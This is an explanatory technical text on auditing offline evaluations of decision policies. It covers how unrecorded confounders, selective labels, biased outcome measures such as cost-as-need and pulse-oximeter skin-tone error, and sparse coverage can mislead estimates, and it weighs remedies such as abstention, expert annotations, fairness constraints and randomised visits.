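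Steier suggests trusting an estimate if its range is narrow and collecting data on the confounder if the range is wide. But a range can be narrow only because the analyst chose a small Λ. An auditor should report the break-even Λ and the reasons for thinking the true value is higher or lower.

### Why the range widens over a sequence

When a policy makes several decisions, the possible errors in the weights multiply. In the earlier example with monthly decisions, a member of group A who got five visits in a row had a weight of 32. At Λ = 2, each month's factor could be between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2, so the weight could be between 7.6 and 243. After ten months of visits, the weight would be 1,024 without this uncertainty, but at Λ = 2 it could be between 58 and about 59,000.

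Unrecorded reasons for decisions can cause large errors even with unlimited data. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients will do well and half will not, and doctors can partly tell which. In one version, doctors treat 59% of the patients who will do well and 41% of those who will not at each step.

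| Number of decisions | Good outcomes among patients treated every time | Good outcomes among patients never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |

After ten decisions, a useless treatment appears to raise the success rate from 3% to 97%. Each decision reveals a little more of what the doctors knew, so almost all patients treated every time are from the half who were going to do well.

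Namkoong and colleagues then study a milder case, in which an unrecorded reason affects only one decision. They suggest this could be realistic for antibiotics in sepsis, because an undiagnosed heart condition might delay the first dose, but staff might then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulator, they compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start.

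They measure confounding with Γ, which compares the odds for any two values of the unrecorded factor, while Λ compares each value with the average. In the example with relatives, Λ is 1.5 and Γ is 2.25. On simulated records with a true Γ of 5, their method still showed that antibiotics were better for an assumed Γ of up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which adjusted each weight by the largest allowed factor, showed this only up to 1.75. The result depends on knowing which decision the unrecorded reason affected.

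Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step of a sequence that continues indefinitely. With enough data, their method converges to the narrowest possible range, although computing it exactly is difficult. This seems to contradict the pessimism of Namkoong and colleagues. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, traces the difference to Kallus and Zhou's assumption that the unrecorded factor takes a new, independent value at each step. An earthquake at an oil field, which might influence a central bank's decision in one quarter, could fit this assumption. A patient's poverty or undocumented chronic illness violates it because it lasts from one decision to the next.

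Bruns-Smith compared the two cases on four simulated tasks, with confounding only at the first step. The table shows each method's lower bound on the candidate policy's value.

| Steps in the task | Value without confounding | Lower bound, new factor at each step | Lower bound, lasting factor allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 8 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |
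| 20 | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |

For the 20-step task, the past policy's value was about −18 in the main experiment. The bound of −16.0 would therefore support the candidate policy, while −64.5 does not show which policy is better. The last column uses the method of Namkoong and colleagues, which measures confounding on a stricter scale. When Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same numerical limit, the Namkoong bounds improved for the two shorter tasks but remained unusable for the other two.

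The range also widens with the horizon when the factor is new at each step. Bruns-Smith computed bounds for up to 200 steps on two tasks, and the gap between the lower bound and the value without confounding grew in both. Rawat describes a calculation that helps explain this growth, because it subtracts a penalty at each step for the worst effect an unrecorded confounder could have.

A single decision in group A shows how such a penalty works at Λ = 2. The worst third of the visited members includes all 200 failures, so its success rate is only 40%. The cautious estimate for called members is 60%, halfway between this rate and the visited members' average of 80%. The lower limit for the whole group is therefore 70%, the same as before. In a sequence of decisions, the reduced estimate for one step becomes part of the estimate for the step before it, where the method subtracts another penalty.

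Knowledge of how a process works can reduce how much unrecorded reasons could change the result. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, on how far the unrecorded factor can change the odds of reaching each next state. With this limit set to 2, the candidate policy in the eight-step task stayed ahead of past practice for every tested limit on the decision odds, up to 10. Without the second limit, the advantage could vanish before the limit on the decision odds reached 3. In medicine, someone would have to justify the second limit from knowledge of the disease. Steier also mentions using recorded stand-ins for the missing factor, but this requires assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to it.

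The assumption that a new unrecorded factor arises at each step is hard to defend for sepsis policies with up to 20 decisions, because a factor such as frailty can influence treatment throughout a stay. Allowing for lasting factors may leave a range of possible results too wide to be useful, so an auditor may have to report that the records are not enough to settle the question.

### Bounds when decisions hide the outcome

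An unrecorded reason can also distort estimates of how well a model predicts when outcomes are known only for some people, such as defendants released on bail or applicants who received loans. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume a limit on the difference in outcomes instead of the difference in decision odds. For example, they might assume that applicants without a loan would default at most twice as often as borrowers with the same recorded features. They argue that this limit is easier to judge because a past decision may combine several people's choices. A bank may offer a loan, for instance, but the applicant may turn it down for a better offer elsewhere.

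Rambachan and colleagues show that the marginal sensitivity model and similar models always imply limits on outcomes. At Λ = 2, for example, the failure rate that called members would have had with a visit had to be between half and twice the visited members' rate.

The assumed limit can easily be too small. In the earlier bail example, 10% of the 60 released defendants failed to return, and 30% of the 40 kept in jail would have done so. An analyst who assumed that the second rate was between one and two times the first would put the overall rate between 10% and 14%, below the true rate of 18%.

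Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of the borrowers defaulted within five months. Among borrowers, a standard risk score had a larger mean squared error for those with below-median income than for the rest. This gap could vanish among all applicants only if those without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The published mean squared errors seem too large for a default rate of 2%, so the figure of 1.69 may be more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding about the bank.

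The conclusion also depends on the measure of accuracy. The score ranked applicants by risk about equally well in both income groups, so that measure showed no gap to explain. Unrecorded reasons could still affect who gets credit. The researchers built a second score that allowed for the possibility that applicants without a loan were up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the least risky third, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of applications.

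In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) put no limit on what the missing outcomes could be. They ask whether an alternative to an existing rule could make fewer errors in each of two groups without widening the gap between the groups' shares of positive decisions. To test this, they fill in every missing outcome as if the existing rule had been right. This makes the existing rule as hard to beat as possible, so an alternative that still beats it does so whatever the true outcomes are.

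Suppose the existing rule predicts that all 100 defendants in the bail example will fail to return. Six of the 60 released did fail, and the test assumes that all 40 detained defendants would have failed too. The rule is right about 46 people and wrong about 54. Predicting that everyone will return would be wrong about only 46, so it is more accurate even in the case most favourable to the existing rule. If the judge had released only 40 people, four of whom failed, the existing rule could have been right about up to 64, and the records could not show that predicting everyone will return was more accurate.

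When the test rejects a rule, Liu and colleagues can construct a new one with the largest improvement in accuracy that they can guarantee for both groups. The method requires recorded outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so it cannot assess a rule for people whom judges never release. The researchers have not yet applied it to real data.

### Checking covariate balance

Some errors in the weights can be detected from the records. If the weights are right, visited and called members should be similar on every recorded feature after weighting, a property called covariate balance. Before weighting, group B makes up 1% of visited members in the outreach log and 33% of called members. With correct weights, it makes up 20% of both. With weights from the propensity model that ignores group membership, group B's share of visited members would still be 1%, so this check would reveal that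 the model is wrong.

An auditor should also check balance within each group, which would reveal the gap in group B's rural districts.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tested whether weighting made patients who had received different sequences of treatment more alike. They used the usual sepsis set-up, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. On test data, weighting improved balance for the typical feature only in the first two steps, or the first four when five levels of fluid were the only treatments. After that, the weighted patients differed more than the unweighted ones. Training the propensity model on shorter stays sometimes extended the improvement by one step and sometimes made no difference.

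Spear and colleagues show that capping or normalising the weights only appears to solve the problem. After many steps, nearly every patient's weight exceeds the cap, so nearly all patients get the same weight and the comparison is effectively unweighted. Normalising has a similar effect when few patients remain in each sequence. If only one patient received a certain sequence, that patient's normalised weight is 1 whatever the propensities are. The weighted patients then look about as similar as they did before weighting, which can hide that the weights have stopped working.

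Spear and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. Either existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias, from unrecorded confounders or a wrong propensity model, or current balance measures are too noisy to assess such long sequences. They conclude that in either case, nobody can call these studies statistically robust.

One of their own checks shows that noise affects the balance results. Balance improved for three steps on the larger training set, but for only two when they reduced that set to the size of the test set. By the third step, few patients share the same sequence of treatments.

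Passing the check does not rule out an unrecorded confounder, so the researchers are only partly right when they also describe it as a test for unrecorded confounding. In the example with relatives, weighting would balance every recorded feature in group A, even though the entire apparent benefit of visits came from something missing from the log.

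## Bias that coverage analysis cannot show

Coverage measures, importance weights and sensitivity bounds all treat the recorded outcomes and features as correct. A log that records the wrong outcome or condition for some people can be misleading even where every group often received every action.

### Admissions that never reach the log

Suppose a quarter of group B's hospital admissions happen at hospitals that don't report to the health plan. The plan assumes that a member stayed out of hospital unless it receives a report, so the log counts these admissions as successes. The log records 196 admissions among the 490 members of group B who got a phone call. If that is three-quarters of the total, there were actually about 261, and calls succeeded about 47% of the time instead of 60%.

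| Group B | In the log | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of calls | 60% | 46.7% |
| Success rate of visits | 70% | 60% |
| Benefit of a visit | 10 points | 13.3 points |
| Success rate under past practice | 60.2% | 46.9% |
| Gap to group A under past practice | 14.8 points | 28.1 points |

The coverage figures don't change, because they don't use outcomes. Better coverage wouldn't help. Suppose the plan had tossed a coin for each member of group B, resulting in 250 visits and 250 calls. Every weight would be 2, the effective sample size would be 250, and no unrecorded reason could have influenced the choice. With a quarter of admissions missing, the success rate of calls in the log would still be 60%.

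Visits still look better than calls because the same share of admissions is missing after both. But almost half of the gap between the groups is missing from the log. Visits also appear to add ten points in each group, so the log gives no reason to favour group B when visits are limited, even though a visit there prevents a third more admissions.

If the share of hospital admissions missing from the log differs between actions, the log can even rank the actions wrongly. For example, care workers who visit might send sick members to a small local hospital that doesn't report its admissions. If the log contained every admission after a call but only half of those after a visit, it could show admissions after 40% of calls and 30% of visits when the true rate for visits was 60%.

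An analyst can easily overlook this error because the log has an outcome for everyone, unlike with selective labels, where some people's outcomes are visibly missing.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

An accurate log can also mislead if the outcome it records is a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems use to find patients with complex needs. The program uses one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile for a care-management programme, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

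The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. It included the program's scores, the patients' later costs and their medical records.

| At equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

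The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport problems, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Excluding race from the program's inputs did not prevent this.

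The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The calculation used patients' health during the year the score was meant to predict, which no program could know in advance. When the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black. This is a more realistic guide to what predicting a different outcome can achieve.

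Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

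A learned policy would have the same problem if its reward were money saved. If members of group B get less care when they are ill, keeping one of them well saves less money, so the policy would give it a lower value.

### Oxygen readings and patient states

Measurement errors can also affect the description of the patient. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. The reference method is to analyse a sample of arterial blood. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of by eye.

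For the same arterial oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, a difference large enough to matter near a treatment threshold. When arterial oxygen was 92% or lower, the device showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device model. False alarms were less common for dark skin. The standard accuracy measure, which averages errors of both kinds, did not vary consistently with skin tone.

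These were inexpensive home devices, and hospital logs come from other models. Studies of hospital oximeters show a similar bias, but less consistently. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco in which oximeter error varied significantly with skin pigmentation. According to Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025), the oximeters in that study read too low overall but were especially poor at detecting low oxygen in patients with dark skin. The average error can therefore look harmless, or even cautious, while the device fails to detect low oxygen in the patients who most need treatment.

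Older studies mostly used race instead of measured skin tone. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the oximeter missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* cites a large intensive-care study in which such misses were nearly three times as common in Black patients. It argues that most of these studies cannot show that every model has the problem, because they pool devices from different manufacturers. Martin and colleagues also mention a study of 400 hospital patients that found no effect of skin tone, though it relied on subjective judgements of skin colour.

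If the oximeter reading helps define a patient's state, two patients with readings of 95% may share a state even though one has much less oxygen in the blood. The policy then learns the same treatment for both.

As an invented example, suppose some patients with a normal reading actually have low oxygen. Extra oxygen lowers their death rate from 30% to 10%. For the other patients, it slightly raises the death rate, from 10% to 12%.

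| Per 1,000 patients with a normal reading | Low oxygen that the device missed | Deaths without extra oxygen | Deaths with extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 50 | 110 | 119 |
| Darker skin | 150 | 130 | 117 |

If nine in ten patients in the log have lighter skin, the combined death rate is 11.2% without extra oxygen and 11.9% with it. The policy would therefore withhold extra oxygen from everyone with a normal reading, causing 13 more deaths per 1,000 patients with darker skin. This would happen even if staff had given oxygen by coin toss, which would give perfect coverage in both groups.

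Adding skin tone to the state would let the policy treat the groups differently. But hospitals more often record race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone, and dividing the records by group leaves fewer for each. Even with skin tone in the state, the policy could not identify which of the 150 patients had low oxygen.

The same error can enter a severity score or a reward. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study in which scoring based on oxygen readings found roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. Sleep apnea would look milder in the records of Black patients. A policy rewarded for keeping oxygen readings in the normal range is also rewarded when a patient's reading is normal but their actual oxygen level is too low.

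It is less clear how much this changes the treatment patients receive. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that missed low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients. It found some signs that Black patients with missed low oxygen get worse treatment than White patients with the same problem, but there were too few comparable studies to draw a firm conclusion.

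Regulators have responded slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, and published draft guidance in January 2025. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is not binding and not yet in force. It recommends that manufacturers test devices on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and re-evaluate models already on sale. The current international standard requires only ten people and does not mention skin tone. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing this guidance only a second-tier priority in October 2026.

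Martin and colleagues consider the draft too lenient. The draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points across the range of skin tones, which is as large as the biggest average difference in their study. Better devices would also not correct existing logs such as MIMIC-III.

### Checks that can reveal these errors

To detect this bias, an auditor needs information from outside the original log, or at least a second measure within it. One approach is to compare several outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms in the same way, one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

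| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms found fairly similar shares of cost and illness, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first to the last. A change this large shows that the choice of outcome matters for the group. A small change would not rule out bias, because costs, diagnoses and hospital admissions all depend on access to care, and a group with poor access could look healthy on all three.

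Linking outside records can fill in missing outcomes. The outreach plan could match its members to a regional database that includes the hospitals that don't report to the plan. This assumes the database is complete and matching works equally well for both groups. If matching failed for one in five of the missing admissions after calls in group B, the corrected success rate would be about 49%, still above the true 47%. Martin and colleagues linked 94% of their patients to a national audit, but ethnic group was still missing for 111 of the 848 linked patients.

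A third check is whether people with the same score are, on average, equally healthy in each group. For a health measure Y and score R, this means E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]. The result depends on the choice of Y. The care-management program passes if Y is cost and fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions. In the outreach log, a model that gives called members of group B a 40% risk of admission would match the recorded rate exactly, although the true rate is 53%.

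The check therefore assumes that Y is equally accurate in both groups and does not share the score's errors. A count of diagnoses does not fully meet this assumption, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on a doctor's judgement but exist only for patients who had the test. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, which supports the main finding.

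An auditor can also check a sample of the recorded successes by hand. Recorded admissions don't need checking, because they all happened. In group B, the log lists 294 called members as having stayed out of hospital, but about 65 of them (22%) were really admitted. If the auditor contacted 100 of the 294 at random, about 22 would report an admission. The 95% interval would run from 15% to 31%, which would put the success rate of calls between 41% and 51% and rule out the recorded 60%.

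This assumes that members remember correctly and that those who answer resemble those who don't. Someone who is in hospital or has died will not answer, so the audit could still underestimate the error. The equivalent for oximeters is to compare readings with arterial blood samples, but hospitals mostly take these from very ill patients. One accurate reading also doesn't show that a patient's later readings will be equally accurate. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that when an earlier reading had agreed with a blood sample, a later normal reading was still more likely to miss low blood oxygen in Black patients than in White patients.

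### When experts agree

Experts may notice needs that the recorded outcome misses. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends the researchers' earlier method of filling in missing outcomes where staff nearly always decide the same way. The new version also replaces recorded outcomes with the staff's decisions in such cases, unless the apparent agreement comes from only one or a few workers. To check this, it calculates how the predicted decision would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more.

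The researchers tested the new method on 46,544 calls to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The county's program predicts whether authorities will place a child outside the home, but a child can be at risk without needing placement. Compared with a model trained only on placements, the new method was better at finding cases in which social workers later confirmed the allegations or offered the family services, and about as good at predicting placement. However, confirmations and offers of services are social workers' decisions, so they may reflect some of the same beliefs as the call workers' decisions.

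The method still assumes that staff are right when they agree, and there is no way to check this from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues show the danger of this assumption in a simulation with 20 triage workers, using vital signs from real emergency patients. They score each model on how well it ranks patients by true need, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Simulated bias among the workers | Trained on recorded outcomes only | Trained with agreed decisions added |
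|---|---|---|
| Half the workers turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All workers turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All workers turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The method handles the first two cases because the workers' decisions about women are not nearly unanimous. In the third case they are nearly unanimous, so the method learns the bias as if it were expertise. The researchers suggest watching how much the gap in selection rates between groups changes when the agreed decisions are added. The gap changed by 59 percentage points in the third case and by 10 in the first. But a large change can also be a real correction, as with the switch from cost to chronic conditions, so it is only a warning sign.

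The outreach log resembles the third case. Care workers visited only 2% of group B, well below the 5% at which the method treats staff as agreeing. Unless one or two workers had made most of these decisions, it would classify members of group B as not needing visits. The method relies most on staff where they almost always made the same choice, which is also where coverage of the other choice is lowest.

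### Whether data can choose the outcome

These checks all compare the recorded outcome with something the auditor trusts more. This supports the view that choosing the outcome is a value judgement that no diagnostic can make. Two people can look at the same data and disagree about the cost-based algorithm. It predicts costs equally well for both groups, so someone who wants the care-management programme to save money can accept it, but someone who wants the programme to reach the sickest patients has to reject it.

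Facts can still narrow the choice of what to predict once the people in charge have stated a purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost reasonable, because the programme aims partly to reduce costs. But they also cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall, which makes total cost a weak choice even for a manager who wants to save money. Data can also show the trade-offs. Ranking patients by chronic conditions instead of cost lowers the top group's share of total costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, which some managers may accept in exchange for a group that is sicker and includes more Black patients.

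In Allegheny County, officials chose placement outside the home as the outcome to predict because it is severe and depends less on individual workers' judgement than other outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that the agency might then investigate mainly the families it will separate and overlook those it could help in other ways. More accurate placement records would not settle how to weigh these two concerns.

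Unreported admissions are mostly a factual problem, because almost anyone who uses the outreach log would want them included. But even with a complete log, the plan has to decide whether an admission counts as a failure. Suppose a care worker found that two of the three visited members of group B who went to hospital had pneumonia, and sent them there. If the plan counts a timely admission as a success, visits succeeded nine times out of ten instead of seven. The plan would have to reclassify admissions after phone calls in the same way, and that could change which action looks better.

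## Deciding what to do about an unreliable region

The audit of the outreach log has flagged all of group B. Care workers visited ten of its 380 members in town and none of its 120 members in rural districts. The plan still has to decide whom to visit next year. It can leave group B to its care workers, limit the policy to group A, assume that the two groups respond alike, ask experts, collect new data, or combine these options.

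### Leaving the case to a person

A policy abstains when it makes no recommendation and a person decides instead. The diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues chose abstained in 36 of its 60 patient states. Abstaining makes most sense when the person can observe something that the log doesn't record, such as how confused a member sounds on the phone, and when there is no sign that past decisions were unfair.

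The second condition is doubtful in the outreach programme. If the policy visits everyone in group A while care workers go on treating group B as before, and the observed rates hold, the gap in success rates will grow from about 15 percentage points to 20, almost exactly as much as if the policy called everyone in group B. The plan avoids a recommendation that its records can't support, but it leaves the old practice in place for the people about whom the records are least informative. At ten visits a year, it would take about eight years to collect the 81 visits to group B needed for a reasonably precise estimate, and care workers would still have chosen which members to visit.

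Overriding the care workers without evidence could be worse. The ten visits are consistent with a true success rate of only 40%, in which case visiting all 500 members would lead to 100 more hospital admissions than calling them.

Abstaining is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure with an end date. The plan can also make care workers less likely to fall back on old habits when the policy abstains. The program could tell them that there are few records of visits to members like this one, without implying that a call is better. Care workers could note the reason for each choice, so that the next audit has fewer unrecorded confounders. A manager could compare the two groups' visit rates every month.

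### Restricting the policy to covered cases

The plan could instead specify in advance whom the policy applies to. This works best when a short rule describes the covered region, as OverRule's rules are meant to, and when everyone outside it has another service that is at least as good.

A rule such as "Visit everyone in group A" would also turn an old inequality, the care workers' habit of favoring that group, into written policy. Limiting the policy to covered actions would be even harsher on rural members of group B. Their only covered action is a phone call, so the policy would call all of them, whereas a care worker free to choose might visit a few.

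### Borrowing from group A

The plan could use its 1,000 visits to group A to estimate how well visits would work in group B, but it would have to assume how much the benefit varies between groups. Suppose it assumes that visits add ten percentage points in the average group, with some standard deviation around that figure, and combines this assumption with the data from group B's own ten visits.

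| Assumed standard deviation between groups | Probability that visits help group B |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 98% |
| 10 points | 89% |
| 20 points | 80% |
| No borrowing | 75% |

If the plan required a probability of at least 90%, it would approve visits under the first assumption and reject them under the others. Two groups are too few to estimate the standard deviation, so someone has to choose a value, and the result depends mostly on that choice. For the rural members, who got no visits, the result would depend entirely on it.

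Borrowing is more reasonable with a dozen or more well-recorded groups, because an analyst can then measure how much the benefit varies among them. It also helps to know why the action works. If home visits prevent admissions because care workers find medication mistakes, the visits could well work equally in both groups. If the visits work by getting people to a nearby clinic, rural members would probably gain less. An analyst who borrows should state the assumption next to the estimate and show how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

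### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts may know something about actions that staff rarely tried. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking clinicians to estimate how a recorded patient would have fared under a different treatment. They call each estimate an annotation.

Adding the annotations to the log as if they were extra patients gives wrong results. Suppose half of patients always recover and half never do, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a true success rate of 50%. The log contains one patient of each kind. If an expert correctly annotates an untried treatment for the patient who recovers, and an analyst adds the annotation as a new record, patients who recover seem twice as common as the others. The estimated success rate of a policy that gives them the new treatment then rises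 to 67%. Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each patient's real outcome and annotations a combined weight of 1, which keeps the mix of patients the same.

The method was tested on 50 simulated sepsis logs of 1,000 patients each, with rewards from −1 to +1. A program generated the annotations, so no human expert took part.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error | Effective sample size | Worse policies judged at least as good as past practice |
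|---|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.113 | 77 | 34% |
| Log and perfect annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 4.5% |
| Log and annotations that assume past practice afterwards | 0.070 | 994 | 22% |
| The same annotations after a correction | 0.028 | 994 | 4.2% |

The third row is closer to what a clinician could provide. To give a perfect annotation, a clinician would have to predict what would happen if the patient got a different treatment now and was then treated according to the candidate policy for the rest of the stay. Clinicians are more likely to imagine usual care afterwards. The correction estimates the difference between these two outcomes using a model built from the log, so it is also weak where the log has little data.

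The effective sample size is the same in the last three rows, although the error in the third is more than five times that in the second. This is because an annotation counts toward the effective sample size whether or not the expert is right. An auditor who accepts annotations should therefore also report the effective sample size for the log alone.

Experts' mistakes affect the estimate most where coverage is poorest. If every case has a full set of annotations and all actions get equal weight, Tang and Wiens's formula for the bias implies that the experts' average error is multiplied by one minus the propensity when it enters the estimate. For visits, 50% of the error would remain in group A. Among group B's town members, where the estimate would combine ten real outcomes with 370 expert opinions, 97% would remain, and among its rural members, all of it would.

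Suppose visits would keep 75% of the rural members out of hospital, but the experts say 60%. The estimate for those members would be 15 points too low, and the plan could not detect the error from the log. The plan's own care workers have hardly ever visited group B, perhaps partly because they expected little benefit, so using their annotations could put the old bias back into the data. The simulation did not test this, because its past decisions followed the best possible policy with some random deviations, and no group got worse care.

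Tang and Wiens recommend annotations only for policies that have already passed every check on past records, partly because experts' time is expensive. In the sepsis set-up, with 25 treatments, 19,275 patients and an average of 13 steps, a full set would take about six million annotations. The outreach plan would need only 490 for visits to group B, but the policy of visiting everyone has failed the coverage check for that group, so their advice rules out using annotations to make up for the failure. Experts could still help decide which untried actions are safe enough to test. They should give their opinions without knowing what the candidate policy recommends, and an auditor can measure their accuracy on past cases whose outcomes they haven't seen.

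### Requiring the policy to treat groups alike

Another response is to build a fairness rule into the learning, such as counterfactual fairness, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*. A policy is counterfactually fair if a person would have the same chance of each action had their sex, ethnicity or other sensitive attribute been different, with their past treatment unchanged.

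Leaving ethnicity out of the data isn't enough if it affects something else that the policy uses. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. Suppose one group reports an average pain score of 5 and another averages 6. The method gives each patient two scores, one for each group they might have belonged to. A patient in the first group who reports 6 is one point above average, so their two scores are 6 and 7. A patient in the second group who reports 7 gets the same two scores, so the policy has to treat both patients alike.

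In a sequence of decisions, the method repeats this at every step. It predicts each person's next state from their current state, treatment and group, then subtracts the prediction from the observed next state. It adds this difference to the prediction for the same person in the other group. This assumes that individual differences add to the group's average, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can be restrictive.

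The method was applied to 207 patients at risk of harm from opioids in a study called PowerED. Each week for 12 weeks, a program gave each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient's attribute changed.

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Estimated value |
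|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 44% | 59% | 61% | 39% | 56.9 to 57.3 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 10% | 10% | 8% | 21% | 57.0 to 57.2 |
| Counterfactually fair method | 6% | 8% | 7% | 16% | 56.9 to 57.1 |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.5 to 56.7 |

The new method was the fairest of the three learned policies, but leaving out the attribute achieved most of the improvement. Greater fairness did not seem to lower the score much. However, random choice also scored less than one point below the best policy, so any real loss would be hard to detect in these data.

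The last row also shows why such a rule can't replace missing evidence. A policy that ignores everything about the patient is perfectly fair by this measure. In the outreach programme, visiting everyone, calling everyone and tossing a coin for each member would all treat the groups alike. To choose among them, the plan has to know how well visits work in group B, which the rule can't show.

Wang and colleagues' guarantees assume good coverage and no unrecorded confounders. Their upper bound on the policy's loss grows without limit as coverage approaches zero. Their definition of fairness also holds past treatment fixed, so it doesn't make up for care that someone unfairly missed. A fairness rule is useful when the records are good enough to compare the actions but the policy might still distribute them unequally.

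### Randomising visits

The plan can learn how well visits work in group B only by making new visits there. Estimating a 70% success rate to within 10 percentage points takes 81 randomised visits (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 80.7), which is 8% of the 1,010 visits the plan made last year. If the plan moved these visits from group A, where one admission seems to be prevented for every ten visits, it could expect about eight more admissions in that group, offset by about eight fewer in group B if visits work equally well there.

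Comparing visits with calls takes more data than estimating one success rate. With 81 visits, 419 calls and a true advantage of 10 percentage points for visits, the difference would be statistically significant only 43% of the time. Assigning all 500 members of group B by coin toss would raise this to only 65%, and reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 700 people, 350 in each arm. But even with 81 visits, the better action would have the higher observed rate about 96% of the time. That may be enough for a plan that has to choose one action anyway and can change it later.

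A simple draw of 81 from group B would include only about 19 rural members, and their estimated success rate would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. To learn about both parts of the group, the plan could be to draw 81 members in town and 81 in the rural districts. The chance of a visit would then be 21% in town and 68% in the rural districts, so the importance weights for visits would be 4.7 and 1.5. The effective sample size for visiting all of group B would rise from 10 to about 128.

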